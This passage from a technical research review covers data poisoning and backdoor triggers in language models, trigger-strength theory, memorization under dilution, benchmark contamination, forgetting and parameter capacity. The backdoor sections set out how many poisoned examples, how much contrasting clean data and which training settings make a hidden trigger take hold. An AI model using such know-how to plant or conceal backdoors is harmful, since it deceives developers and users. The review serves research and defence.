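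The formula also gives a nearly constant count of poisoned examples once there is enough clean data for contrast. Attributing half the trait to the trigger takes 1,763 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, and 1,502 with a million. This could help explain why backdoors in pretraining need roughly constant counts, because a web corpus contains plenty of text without the trigger. But Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and the regression does not account for forgetting.

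### Evidence for and against the regression

Measurements inside the models support the explanation. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and the original model on the same prompts, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the internal state in the direction associated with an instruction to answer in German. A model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone had learned something about German that did not show in its answers. Its internal state had moved a little in that direction, by 100 units when the prompt contained Michael and 51 when it contained another name.

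With 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, the shift for Michael grew to 600 units, while the shift for other names was almost perpendicular to the German direction. This matches the regression's prediction that clean data turns a weak general association into a strong association with the trigger.

If the explanation is right, the effect should also disappear without a trigger. When the researchers removed the names from every example, the share of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

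The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. With bird names, the most effective clean examples gave modern names for the same species as the poisoned ones. This requirement was looser in the reward-hacking experiment, where general instructions still raised misalignment from 6.7% to 9.7%, but maths problems did not raise it.

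Other results fit the regression less well. Its predicted peak is at a poisoned fraction of √*r*/(1 + √*r*), which is one half when the clean and poisoned tasks are identical. For German, the observed peaks were at 30% and 35%, which implies an *r* of only about 0.2 to 0.3, even though both kinds of prompt asked for number lists in the same format. For bird names, the smaller Gemma model did best with 8% or 15% poison, which would require an *r* of about 0.03 or less.

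The regression also implies that training only on poisoned examples can never link more than about 3% of the trait to the trigger. But Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data, and it did so every time after 200,000. In some models, enough exposures can evidently make up for a lack of clean examples for contrast.

A different experiment with a teacher misaligned only towards Michael contradicts the prediction that more examples of both kinds always help. About 4,700 poisoned lists among 100,000 produced misaligned answers 70% of the time, while 150,000 among 300,000 did so only 26% of the time. With the same illustrative constants, the regression gives *v* as 75% and 98% for these two mixtures.

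### How much poison and how much contrast?

Contrast can't replace the poisoned examples entirely. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned lists. The highest rate of German answers during training averaged 21% with 500 poisoned lists, 41% with 650 and 78% with 1,500. Training made ten passes over the data, so the minimum for any German answers was between 4,000 and 5,000 exposures to poisoned lists.

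That minimum depended on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, none of the nine runs produced any German answers, even though smaller batches meant more training steps. With batches of 256, which contained an average of 1.3 poisoned examples each, two of the three runs reached 24%.

Too much clean data could also weaken the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists and a batch size of 128, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. This suggests the model needs about one poisoned example per batch, though not strictly. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, when an average batch contained less than half a poisoned example.

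Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked when the poisoned documents were hundreds of batches apart. The results may differ because their documents showed the unwanted behaviour directly, whereas a list of numbers gives a faint signal of German. The type of training also differed. Clarke and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When they instead trained all of Gemma's parameters, the model learned the backdoor in all nine runs but later lost it in six.

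The optimizer also mattered. Gemma did not learn the German backdoor at any of three learning rates when trained with plain SGD instead of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The researchers note that the SGD runs may not have trained the model enough.

Repetition seems to have mattered less. Models that saw 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones, each only once, answered in German 84% of the time. Models that saw a tenth as many lists, ten times each, did so 72% and 77% of the time in two sets of runs. Both groups had almost the same number of exposures and steps.

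Clean data weakens the effect of poisoned examples when nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger in the prompt, which made 19% to 25% of its answers to other questions misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced that share to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. When the poisoned examples instead began with an instruction to be malicious, a model trained with the same amount of added clean data gave misaligned answers 49% to 54% of the time with that instruction and at most 5.4% of the time without it.

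### A weaker trigger needs a larger share

The triggers discussed so far were either present or absent, but a trigger in an image can also be faint enough that normal variation between images partly hides it. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when only a fraction *f* of one class contains it.

In their model, the training data has two classes of points, each forming a bell-shaped cloud. An attacker takes a fraction *f* of one class, moves those points a distance *s* in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The distance *s* is the trigger's strength. The attack succeeds if moving a new point by the same amount makes the classifier assign it to the wrong class.

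Seddik and Seddik compare two classifiers, one of which is linear and can't learn new features. Its weight in the trigger direction is proportional to *fs*, and the trigger moves a test point by *s*, so the trigger changes the classifier's output in proportion to *fs*².

The other classifier has a neuron that responds to the square of a point's position along one direction. In this idealized case of feature learning, that direction lines up with the trigger. The squared response is proportional to *fs*² and multiplies a quantity that grows as *s*², so the total effect is proportional to *fs*⁴.

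As the poisoned fraction *f* falls, the trigger strength *s* must grow as *f*<sup>−1/2</sup> in the linear classifier and as *f*<sup>−1/4</sup> in the one that learns features to keep the attack equally successful. If *f* falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong in the one that learns features.

The researchers tested these exponents on simulated data and on Gaussian distributions fitted to three image datasets, with 1% to 36% of the data poisoned. The results closely matched both predictions. On the data modeled on handwritten digits, with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. In a neural network trained both ways, the attack also worked with a weaker trigger when the network could learn features.

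Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant counts in language models. But their theory uses only fractions and treats the amount of data as infinite, so it doesn't include the number of poisoned examples. If the trigger's strength stays the same, keeping *fs*⁴ constant means keeping *f* constant, so a corpus 100 times larger would need 100 times as many poisoned examples. Feature learning makes small fractions more dangerous, but it does not by itself make the required count constant.

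For extremely strong triggers, the fraction barely affects the success rate. As *s* grows, the success rate approaches a ceiling of about 98% for any small fraction when clean accuracy is 93%. A word that never occurs in clean text may be closer to this case than a faint mark on an image, because no clean example contains even part of it. That would agree with the argument from conditional share, though the theory doesn't model language.

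An attacker may also be unable to use a stronger trigger on the finished model. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the trigger strength fixed at test time and varied it only during training. The attack worked best at an intermediate training strength and weakened as the strength increased further. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they have little influence on what the classifier learns. An image network trained with 5% poisoned data showed the same peak.

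This theory is also stated in terms of fractions. For one common loss, Flynn and colleagues' formula implies that the classifier's maximum sensitivity to the trigger falls roughly as the square root of the poisoned fraction. If the fraction were 100 times smaller, the classifier would be about a tenth as sensitive, even at the training strength that maximizes sensitivity.

### Damage to general quality

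Attackers may also want to make a model worse at everything, or corrupted data may do so by accident. The power law that Halder and colleagues fitted to this damage, mentioned in the previous section, is

Δ ≈ *Cf*<sup>*b*</sup>,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, *f* is the poisoned fraction of the training tokens, and *C* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. If *b* is 2, diluting the poison by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000. If *b* is 1, the damage falls by a factor of 100, and if *b* is 0.5, by only 10.

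In the language models that Halder and colleagues trained, *b* was not a whole number, although a simple argument suggests that it should be 2. A small poisoned fraction *f* moves the model's parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to *f*. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so the damage is proportional to *f*².

To explain this, they built a simplified regression in which each training example informs only one coordinate and rare examples can have extreme values. A simpler calculation with averages shows that the result depends on how many clean examples each coordinate has.

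Suppose a model estimates 1,000 separate numbers, each by averaging the examples that concern it, and every poisoned example is wrong by 1. If 0.1% of 3,000 examples are poisoned, that makes three. If each concerns a different number, three estimates are wrong by 1/3 and the rest are unaffected, so the average squared error is about 0.0003. With 3 million examples and the same fraction poisoned, each estimate averages 3,000 examples, about three of them poisoned. Every estimate is wrong by about 0.001, and the average squared error is about 0.000001.

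The larger dataset has the same poisoned share as the smaller one and 1,000 times as many poisoned examples, but the damage is more than 300 times smaller. In the smaller dataset, a single poisoned example makes up a third of the evidence for one number, whereas in the larger one, clean examples of the same kind outweigh the poisoned ones for every number. When data is scarce, lowering the poisoned fraction *f* reduces the number of wrong estimates, so the damage is proportional to *f*. When data is plentiful, it makes every error smaller, so the damage is proportional to *f*².

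Halder and colleagues' full model also limits the influence of extreme examples, and adjusting that limit to the amount of poison changes the exponents. For one distribution of extreme values, the exponents are 0.5 when data is scarce and 1 when it is plentiful, and simulations confirmed both.

Applying this to language models requires further assumptions. The poisoned sequences in the pretraining runs contained a trigger, so a model that learned each context separately would have lost only the clean text that those sequences displaced. Any other damage would have to come from parameters that clean and poisoned text share. The researchers also used larger poisoned fractions than most backdoor studies, and they warn that the same power law may not hold for very small fractions.

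## Does a larger corpus weaken the memory of a fixed number of exposures?

In October 2025, Wei and colleagues tested dilution on ordinary text instead of backdoors, using *Hubble*'s two model sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) and two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens). The smaller corpus was the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one, so both contained the same kind of text. The researchers inserted each test text an assigned number of times, and also trained each model without these texts for comparison. They removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, so that each text's assigned number of copies would be close to its true count.

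With the same number of copies of the inserted texts, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less in nearly all the tests when it trained on the larger corpus. The tests covered book and Wikipedia passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions. Training on the larger corpus also made the model better in general. It scored 53.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, while the model trained on the smaller corpus scored 28.0%. Better general prediction should have made the inserted texts easier to complete, so dilution must have outweighed that advantage.

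The number of exposures alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model memorizes these texts. Wei and colleagues go further in their abstract, stating that the frequency of sensitive data relative to corpus size determines the risk of memorization. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it has only two corpus sizes and one run per condition, and they did not estimate how many extra copies would offset the larger corpus.

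### Memorization that dilution did not prevent

In the smaller corpus, 16 copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew most of it to infer the missing details from the 8-billion-parameter model with almost 100% accuracy. Heavily repeated biographies were still not safe in the larger corpus, where the same model could pick out a person's email address from a list of similar ones 86% of the time.

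Detection scores show how memorization depended on exposure count in the larger corpus. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text of the same kind that the researchers left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that the loss separates the two groups perfectly.

| Copies | Books, 1 billion | Books, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion | MMLU, 1 billion | MMLU, 8 billion |
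|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on none of these texts scored between 0.46 and 0.55, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. But at 64 copies, the larger model's scores were almost perfect. A 1,000-character book passage is roughly 250 tokens, so 64 copies make up only about 0.000003% of a 500-billion-token corpus.

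Larger models also memorized from fewer copies. For books and biographies, 16 copies had about the same effect on the 8-billion-parameter model as 64 copies had on the smaller one. The book experiment in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* found the same fourfold difference between models of these sizes, although it used a much stricter test.

Stricter tests of memorization need more copies to detect an effect. For Wikipedia passages in the smaller corpus, 4 copies had a detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model's loss, but the model began to reproduce the next 100 tokens word for word only after 16. A developer who checked only for word-for-word copying might conclude that dilution had worked.

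### Copies that are further apart

Besides lowering a text's share, the larger corpus spread its copies further apart and lengthened the training after the last one. The batches held about 2 million tokens in both cases, which gives these figures:

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Inserted texts per batch | 17 | 3.4 |
| Average gap between 256 copies of a text | about 190 steps | about 930 steps |
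| Average gap between 16 copies of a text | 3,000 steps | about 14,900 steps |
| Average training after the last of 16 copies | about 2,800 steps | about 14,000 steps |

The values in every row change by a factor of about five, and so does the share. The dilution result could therefore come from a weaker average effect on the parameters, from forgetting between copies, or from forgetting after the last copy.

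Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, varying only when the inserted texts appeared. All the copies appeared in one half of training for two models and in a single quarter for the other four. Each text had the same number of copies, and the same share of the whole corpus, in all six models' training data.

The final model had not memorized the copies if they came in the first quarter of training, but if they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained on copies spread throughout. The timing mattered because memorization rose while the copies were appearing, peaked when they stopped, and then decayed, as measured on texts with 256 copies in checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps.

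The two quarters differed in that 36,000 steps of ordinary training followed the first. Total count and overall share were identical across the runs, so neither can explain the difference in results. Denser packing alone can't explain it either, because both quarters packed the copies four times as densely as the even spread.

The model lost the changes from early exposures and kept those from later ones, even though the learning rate should have made the early changes larger. Wei and colleagues raised the rate to a peak over the first 5% of training and then lowered it to a tenth of the peak. I estimate from this schedule that the average rate was about six times higher in the first quarter of training than in the last.

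Forgetting could therefore account for much of the dilution result. Suppose the model remembers only what it saw in the last 25 billion tokens of training. If 16 copies are evenly spaced, four fall in that stretch of the smaller corpus, but an average of only 0.8 do in the larger one. The timing runs don't show that forgetting explains the whole result, though, because they used only the smaller model and the smaller corpus.

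### The gain from one exposure and its decay

Chang, Park and colleagues had already tracked this process step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They resumed training partly trained OLMo models and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects into the data. Some models trained on each passage once. Others trained on it ten times, 100 steps apart, either in the same words or in a new paraphrase each time. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the missing words in fill-in-the-blank questions about the passages.

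Each exposure to a fact raised its probability within a few steps, and then the gain began to fade. If the next exposure came before the gain had faded completely, the gains accumulated, so the fact could become more probable over training even though the model forgot part of it after every exposure.

The gain per exposure was larger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. It did not differ significantly between checkpoints trained on 1.5 trillion tokens and those trained on 170 billion or 500 billion, even when all three used the same learning rate. This makes it less likely that dilution works by reducing how much a heavily trained model learns from each exposure, and forgetting between exposures is a better explanation.

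Chang and colleagues measured that loss by calculating the fraction of the total gain that remained after the last exposure. This fraction fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of further steps grew tenfold, so most of the forgetting came early. They call this a power law, but they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of time. Such a line reaches zero after a finite number of steps, whereas a power law only approaches it.

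They propose a "learnability threshold" at the point where the line would reach zero. If the gap between exposures is longer than this, they argue, a model will never learn the fact, however long it trains. For a given batch size, the threshold would amount to a minimum share of the training data. But the experiment followed the models for only about 1,100 steps after the last of the ten exposures, and the threshold comes from extending the line well beyond that. If forgetting slows down further, a small trace of each exposure could survive and add up.

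Repeating the exact words produced a larger gain per exposure than paraphrasing, even on questions that used different wording, but it also led to faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, the decay constant for exact wording (the slope of the fitted line) was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. By the end of the experiment, the two groups had improved by similar amounts.

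Paraphrases made a clearer difference in the *Hubble* experiments, though not for every kind of text. An attacker who knew only a person's name could extract personal details more accurately from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on many wordings of each biography than from one trained on exact copies, provided the number of exposures was high. But models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions did no better than chance on the originals.

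Chang and colleagues also cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each exposure then produced a larger gain, as expected when it makes up a larger share of its batch, but the model forgot faster. The estimated number of tokens until the gain disappeared fell by a factor of dozens. Taking 16 times as many steps per token would explain only a factor of 16, so the smaller batches seem to have increased forgetting beyond that. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for why larger batches increased verbatim memorization in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*.

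A lower learning rate slowed forgetting. The decay constant for exact copies fell to 0.20 in the most heavily trained checkpoint, but the difference between checkpoints disappeared when they all used the same learning rate. In Wei and colleagues' timing runs, a low learning rate at the end may have protected what the model learned in the last quarter of training.

### Leaked test questions in a growing corpus

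A model can score well on a benchmark by remembering questions and answers that leaked into its training data. Developers would like to know whether diluting the leaked questions in a larger corpus removes this advantage. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into educational web text and compared a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 10,000 questions they had left out.

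Training on 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points in a 124-million-parameter model trained on about 5 billion tokens, twice the compute-optimal amount. With about 37 billion tokens, the same 12 copies had no detectable effect. The effect didn't shrink with every increase in data, since it was 14.7 points at the compute-optimal amount.

When Bordt and colleagues instead increased model size and corpus size together, the advantage from a few copies grew:

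| Model size | Compute-optimal corpus | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies | Gain from 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion tokens | 5.9 points | 14.7 points | 54.2 points |
| 350 million | 7 billion tokens | 11.0 points | 25.2 points | 50.8 points |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion tokens | 15.6 points | 32.1 points | 46.9 points |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion tokens | 15.6 points | 30.3 points | 43.3 points |

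The questions' share of the data fell by a factor of about 13 from the first row to the last, yet the gain from four copies more than doubled. Larger model size more than made up for dilution at first, and the two effects roughly balanced between the last two rows. All four models answered more than 95% of the questions in the final column correctly, so the gap there narrowed because larger models did better on questions they had never seen, not because of dilution.

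The effect of dilution is therefore hidden in the compute-optimal models. In the 124-million-parameter model, it removed the entire benefit of 12 copies.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, well beyond the compute-optimal amount. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by only about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. The earlier model of almost the same size, trained on 32 billion tokens, had gained 15.6 points from four copies and 43.3 from 144.

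The drop is larger than a pure share rule would predict. In a corpus of 210 billion tokens, 144 copies make up about the same share as 22 copies in 32 billion, so under that rule they should have raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. But the two models had different designs, training data and learning rates, so this comparison can't show that the number of copies needed grows faster than the corpus.

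Bordt and Pawelczyk also tried to control how well a model learned a set of facts. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the answers to questions about four invented texts, then inserted more or fewer paraphrases to steer that probability towards a slowly rising target. It had to insert between 0.1 million and 0.8 million tokens of paraphrases per 1,000 steps throughout training. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. They estimate that learning one text robustly took about 0.003% of the training data, but since they used only one corpus size, they could equally have stated the requirement as a number of exposures.

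### How completely a model forgets

In another run, Bordt and colleagues confined all the leaked questions to an early stretch of training, between one and two times the compute-optimal amount of data, then continued with clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the 124-million-parameter model still had an advantage on every group of questions. After 12.5 billion, it had no advantage, even on questions that had appeared 144 times.

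Forgetting was also substantial in a larger model. The researchers inserted questions from four benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, four times each, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary training removed 87% of this gain. The remaining gain was not statistically significant on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as the 1-billion-parameter version to forget the same amount, which matches the ratio of their actual sizes. The number of tokens in compute-optimal training also grows in proportion to model size. If this pattern holds for other models, a larger compute-optimal model forgets no more over its training run than a smaller one. Two models are weak evidence for such a rule, but the rule would help explain why adding data and parameters together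 did so little to weaken the effect of a few copies.

One result from Bordt and colleagues fits poorly with the timing runs. They had placed copies at random, so some questions appeared mostly early in training, some mostly late, and some evenly throughout. The early questions had the least effect, as forgetting would predict, but the evenly spread ones had a greater effect than the late ones. In the *Hubble* models, by contrast, copies in the last quarter of training had the greatest effect.

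The two comparisons differ slightly, because random placement rarely puts every copy of a question near the end, while Wei and colleagues put all of them in the last quarter. Spacing the copies out might help a model retain what it learns, but concentrating them strongly enough at the end might still outweigh that benefit. This is a guess, since neither experiment varied spacing and recency separately.

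### Weight decay and overwriting

Forgetting has at least two possible causes. Training on other text may overwrite what the model learned, and weight decay may erase it whatever the text contains. With AdamW, the direct contribution of an update made at step *s* has shrunk by step *T* to a fraction

*w* = (1 − γ<sub>*s*+1</sub>λ)(1 − γ<sub>*s*+2</sub>λ) … (1 − γ<sub>*T*</sub>λ),

where γ<sub>*i*</sub> is the learning rate at step *i* and λ is the strength of weight decay. When Bordt and colleagues increased λ, their model forgot faster. Forgetting always ran ahead of this formula, however, and it also occurred without any weight decay.

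The formula gives a rough estimate of how much weight decay could contribute to the dilution result of Wei and colleagues. They set λ to 0.1, and the learning rate averaged about 0.00022. If their optimizer applied weight decay as AdamW does, about 35% of an update made at the start would remain at the end of the shorter run, and about 0.5% at the end of the longer one. For a fixed number of evenly spread exposures, the combined contribution would be about 3.2 times smaller in the larger corpus. It would be the same in both corpora if nothing were forgotten, and five times smaller in the larger one if only the exposures' share of the data mattered.

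Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation predicts the opposite of what the timing runs showed. About 40% of the contribution from first-quarter updates would survive to the end, and those updates were larger because the learning rate was higher. Copies in the first quarter should therefore have left about 2.6 times as much in the final parameters as copies in the last quarter. Since the model remembered the late copies and forgot the early ones, training on other text must have overwritten most of what it had learned from the early copies, or later updates must have partly cancelled the early ones.

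Forgetting also depends on whether the other text is new. When Bordt and colleagues continued training on the same 100 million tokens over and over instead of new text, forgetting stopped before the advantage had disappeared. This may be why Tirumala and colleagues, who trained on repeated data, saw memory level off. The amount of new text that follows an exposure may therefore predict forgetting better than the number of training steps.

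Even renewed exposure doesn't always preserve a fact. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained finished chat models further on updated Wikipedia pages and questioned them after every epoch. The models repeatedly learned and forgot facts while their loss kept falling. In the longest run, a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 100 epochs on 100 pages. Its recall peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed, although the number of exposures to each fact kept rising and each fact's share of the data stayed the same.

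This experiment used LoRA on a small, narrow dataset, so it provides little evidence about dilution in ordinary pretraining. The models also became worse at unrelated reasoning and exam questions, so they may still have stored some of the facts that Mousavi and colleagues counted as forgotten, but failed to give them as answers.

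## When does a model see a fact thousands of times and still not learn it?

More frequent exposure can make up for forgetting, but it doesn't increase how much a model's parameters can hold. When the training data contains more than that, the model gets the lowest average loss by storing some patterns and leaving out others, which can include a fact that appears thousands of times.

### How much a parameter can store

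Researchers measure storage in bits. Picking out one university from 300 equally likely ones takes log<sub>2</sub> 300, or about 8.2 bits. A model that has narrowed the choice to ten has stored about 4.9 of those bits, even though it can't yet give the right answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li used this idea to convert their models' loss on invented biographies into stored bits. Each person's attributes came to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. At 1,000 exposures, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

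Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Learning one random string doesn't help a model predict another, so any improvement over guessing must be memorization. As the researchers added strings, the total number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off at a level roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

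Differences in the data and the length of training could explain the gap between the two estimates. Every token of a random string counts towards the total, but a model trained on biographies also has to store sentence patterns and a way to get from a name to an attribute, which may use capacity that isn't counted. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. In a million steps of 2,048 strings each, a model saw every string in a set of 16,000 about 128,000 times. Variety in wording probably matters little, since Allen-Zhu and Li measured almost the same capacity when each biography always used the same sentences.

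Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their estimate of 2 bits per parameter from the loss and tested quantization (rounding the parameters) separately, although Morris and colleagues write that the estimate came from quantization. This estimate and Morris and colleagues' own are both lower bounds on what a network could hold, because training may not find the best parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits. The 2-bit figure is more relevant for biographies, and at that rate a model with 70 million parameters can hold about 140 million bits.

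### The same count and share with different surrounding text

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on data in which biographies of the tested people made up one eighth of the tokens and biographies of 100 million other invented people made up the rest. Each tested fact still had 100 exposures, but the models stored only about a twentieth as much about the tested people as they did without the other biographies. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored only about 77% as much as they had from 100 exposures without the other biographies.

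When the other seven eighths instead repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the loss of capacity disappeared. The tested facts had the same count and share in both cases, so predicting the result also requires knowing something about the surrounding text.

Training on unpredictable text about the 100 million other people probably disturbed the parameters that were starting to store the tested facts, rather than simply filling up the model. When the 200,000 tested people had 100 exposures each, each of the others appeared only 0.2 times on average, and the models learned almost nothing about them. Adding a special token to the start of every tested biography reduced the damage from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, which also suggests interference, because the token adds no capacity.

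### 3,000 appearances and almost no learning

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used ordinary web text as the competing data. Their invented biographies gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, each in one of five possible sentences. They trained Pythia-architecture models from scratch, then gave them the start of a sentence and counted only exact matches as correct. Random guessing scores 0.44%.

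The mixing ratio *r* is the share of training tokens that come from the biographies. With 320,000 people and 32 billion training tokens, a 70-million-parameter model scored 0.4% at a ratio of 0.2, 7.3% at 0.3 and 40.4% at 0.4, averaged over three runs. With 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and jumped to 80% at 0.4.

A higher ratio also means more appearances of each biography, so these runs can't separate share from count. The researchers therefore kept the ratio at 0.2 and trained for longer. The smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens, and the larger one saw each about 200 times over 128 billion. Both stayed near zero. At a ratio of 0.4, however, the larger model had reached 80% after about 100 appearances (estimated from the number of tokens), half as many as at 0.2.

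A check on training settings supplies the fixed-count design for the smaller model:

| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can see a fact many times and still not learn it. The pattern was similar at batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of biographies in each step but leaves their share of the tokens unchanged, so that share seems to be what mattered here.

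The smaller model also had enough capacity to store every biography. Given the ranges Gu and colleagues used for each attribute, a biography contains about 46 bits, so 320,000 of them contain about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of the model's estimated capacity. But storing them all would have left less capacity for web text.

### How training time grows as the ratio falls

Gu and colleagues also measured how long the 70-million-parameter model took to reach a given accuracy. If training time *T* grows in proportion to 1/*r*, the model needs the same number of exposures at every ratio, as in the simplest model of repeated exposure. They describe the growth as linear in 1/*r* for ratios above about 0.4. Below that, training time grew much faster, so the model needed more exposures.

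A curve fitted to the training time *T* needed for 40% accuracy has *T* proportional to exp(1.51/*r*), where *r* is the biographies' share of the training data. Lowering *r* from 0.4 to 0.3 multiplies *T* by about 3.5 on this curve. If the number of exposures needed stayed the same, *T* would grow by a factor of only 1.33. The model therefore needs about 2.6 times as many exposures to each biography to reach the same accuracy. At *r* = 0.25, the actual time was more than twice what the curve predicted.

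Even above 0.4, the required count is only roughly constant. A straight line in 1/*r* implies a constant count only if it passes through zero. In the table, equal counts produced 87.1% accuracy at a ratio of 0.8 but 39.7% at 0.4. According to the fitted curve, reaching 40% accuracy takes more than three times as many exposures at 0.4 as at 0.8. The required count therefore seems to rise throughout the range as the ratio falls, slowly at first and then steeply.

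### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by comparing training to packing a knapsack with the items worth most for their size. The knapsack's size is the model's capacity of *M* bits, and an item's value is how much storing it lowers the expected loss.

Suppose a fraction *f* of all predictions depends on a particular fact. If loss is measured in bits, storing one more bit of the fact lowers the loss on each of those predictions by one bit, so it lowers the expected loss by *f*. If every fact in a collection is equally frequent, each additional bit lowers the expected loss by the same amount until the model has stored all the facts.

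Web text has diminishing returns, because a model first picks up patterns that help with many predictions and then increasingly rare ones. Gu and colleagues assume that a model using *m* bits for web text can reach a loss of

*F*(*m*) = *C* + *Am*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *C* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *A* and α are positive constants. The value of one more bit is the rate at which this loss falls, α*Am*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, multiplied by the web text's share of the data, 1 − *r*.

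Now suppose a model has used its entire capacity for web text. Moving one bit from web text to a fact lowers the expected loss only if

*f* > (1 − *r*) α*AM*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>.

When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1, and the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is

*f*<sub>thres</sub> ≈ α*AM*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>.

The threshold frequency is how often a fact must appear in the training data to be worth storing. A larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text, so it gains less from learning further patterns there, and rarer facts become worth storing. For α = 0.283, a model ten times larger has a threshold about 19 times lower.

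The argument also explains the sudden jump in accuracy. Below the threshold, the best possible model stores none of the facts. Just above it, each fact is worth more than the next bit of web text because the facts are all equally frequent, so all additional capacity goes to facts until the model has stored them all. If the facts take up only a tenth of the capacity, a fairly small increase in model size takes the model from storing none of them to storing all of them.

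The formula doesn't include the length of training, so under this hypothesis learning a fact depends on its share of the data, and the required share depends on model size. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, as in compute-optimal training, the number of exposures at the threshold falls only slowly with model size, as *M*<sup>−α</sup>.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) builds on the same idea, treating pretraining as the distribution of capacity across kinds of data. Its law predicts loss more accurately than formulas that handle model size and data mixture separately. This supports the general idea of capacity allocation, but we can infer little about a threshold for individual facts from average loss on a domain.

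*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model can store only a fixed amount of information, whatever capacity it uses for general rules is unavailable for facts that no rule predicts. The paper also calculates that, in an idealized case where true claims are a tiny fraction of plausible ones, a model that stores *b* bits per fact and accepts every true claim must also accept at least a fraction 2<sup>−*b*</sup> of the false ones. With 2 bits per fact, the model must accept at least a quarter of the false claims, even if its training data contained every true one.

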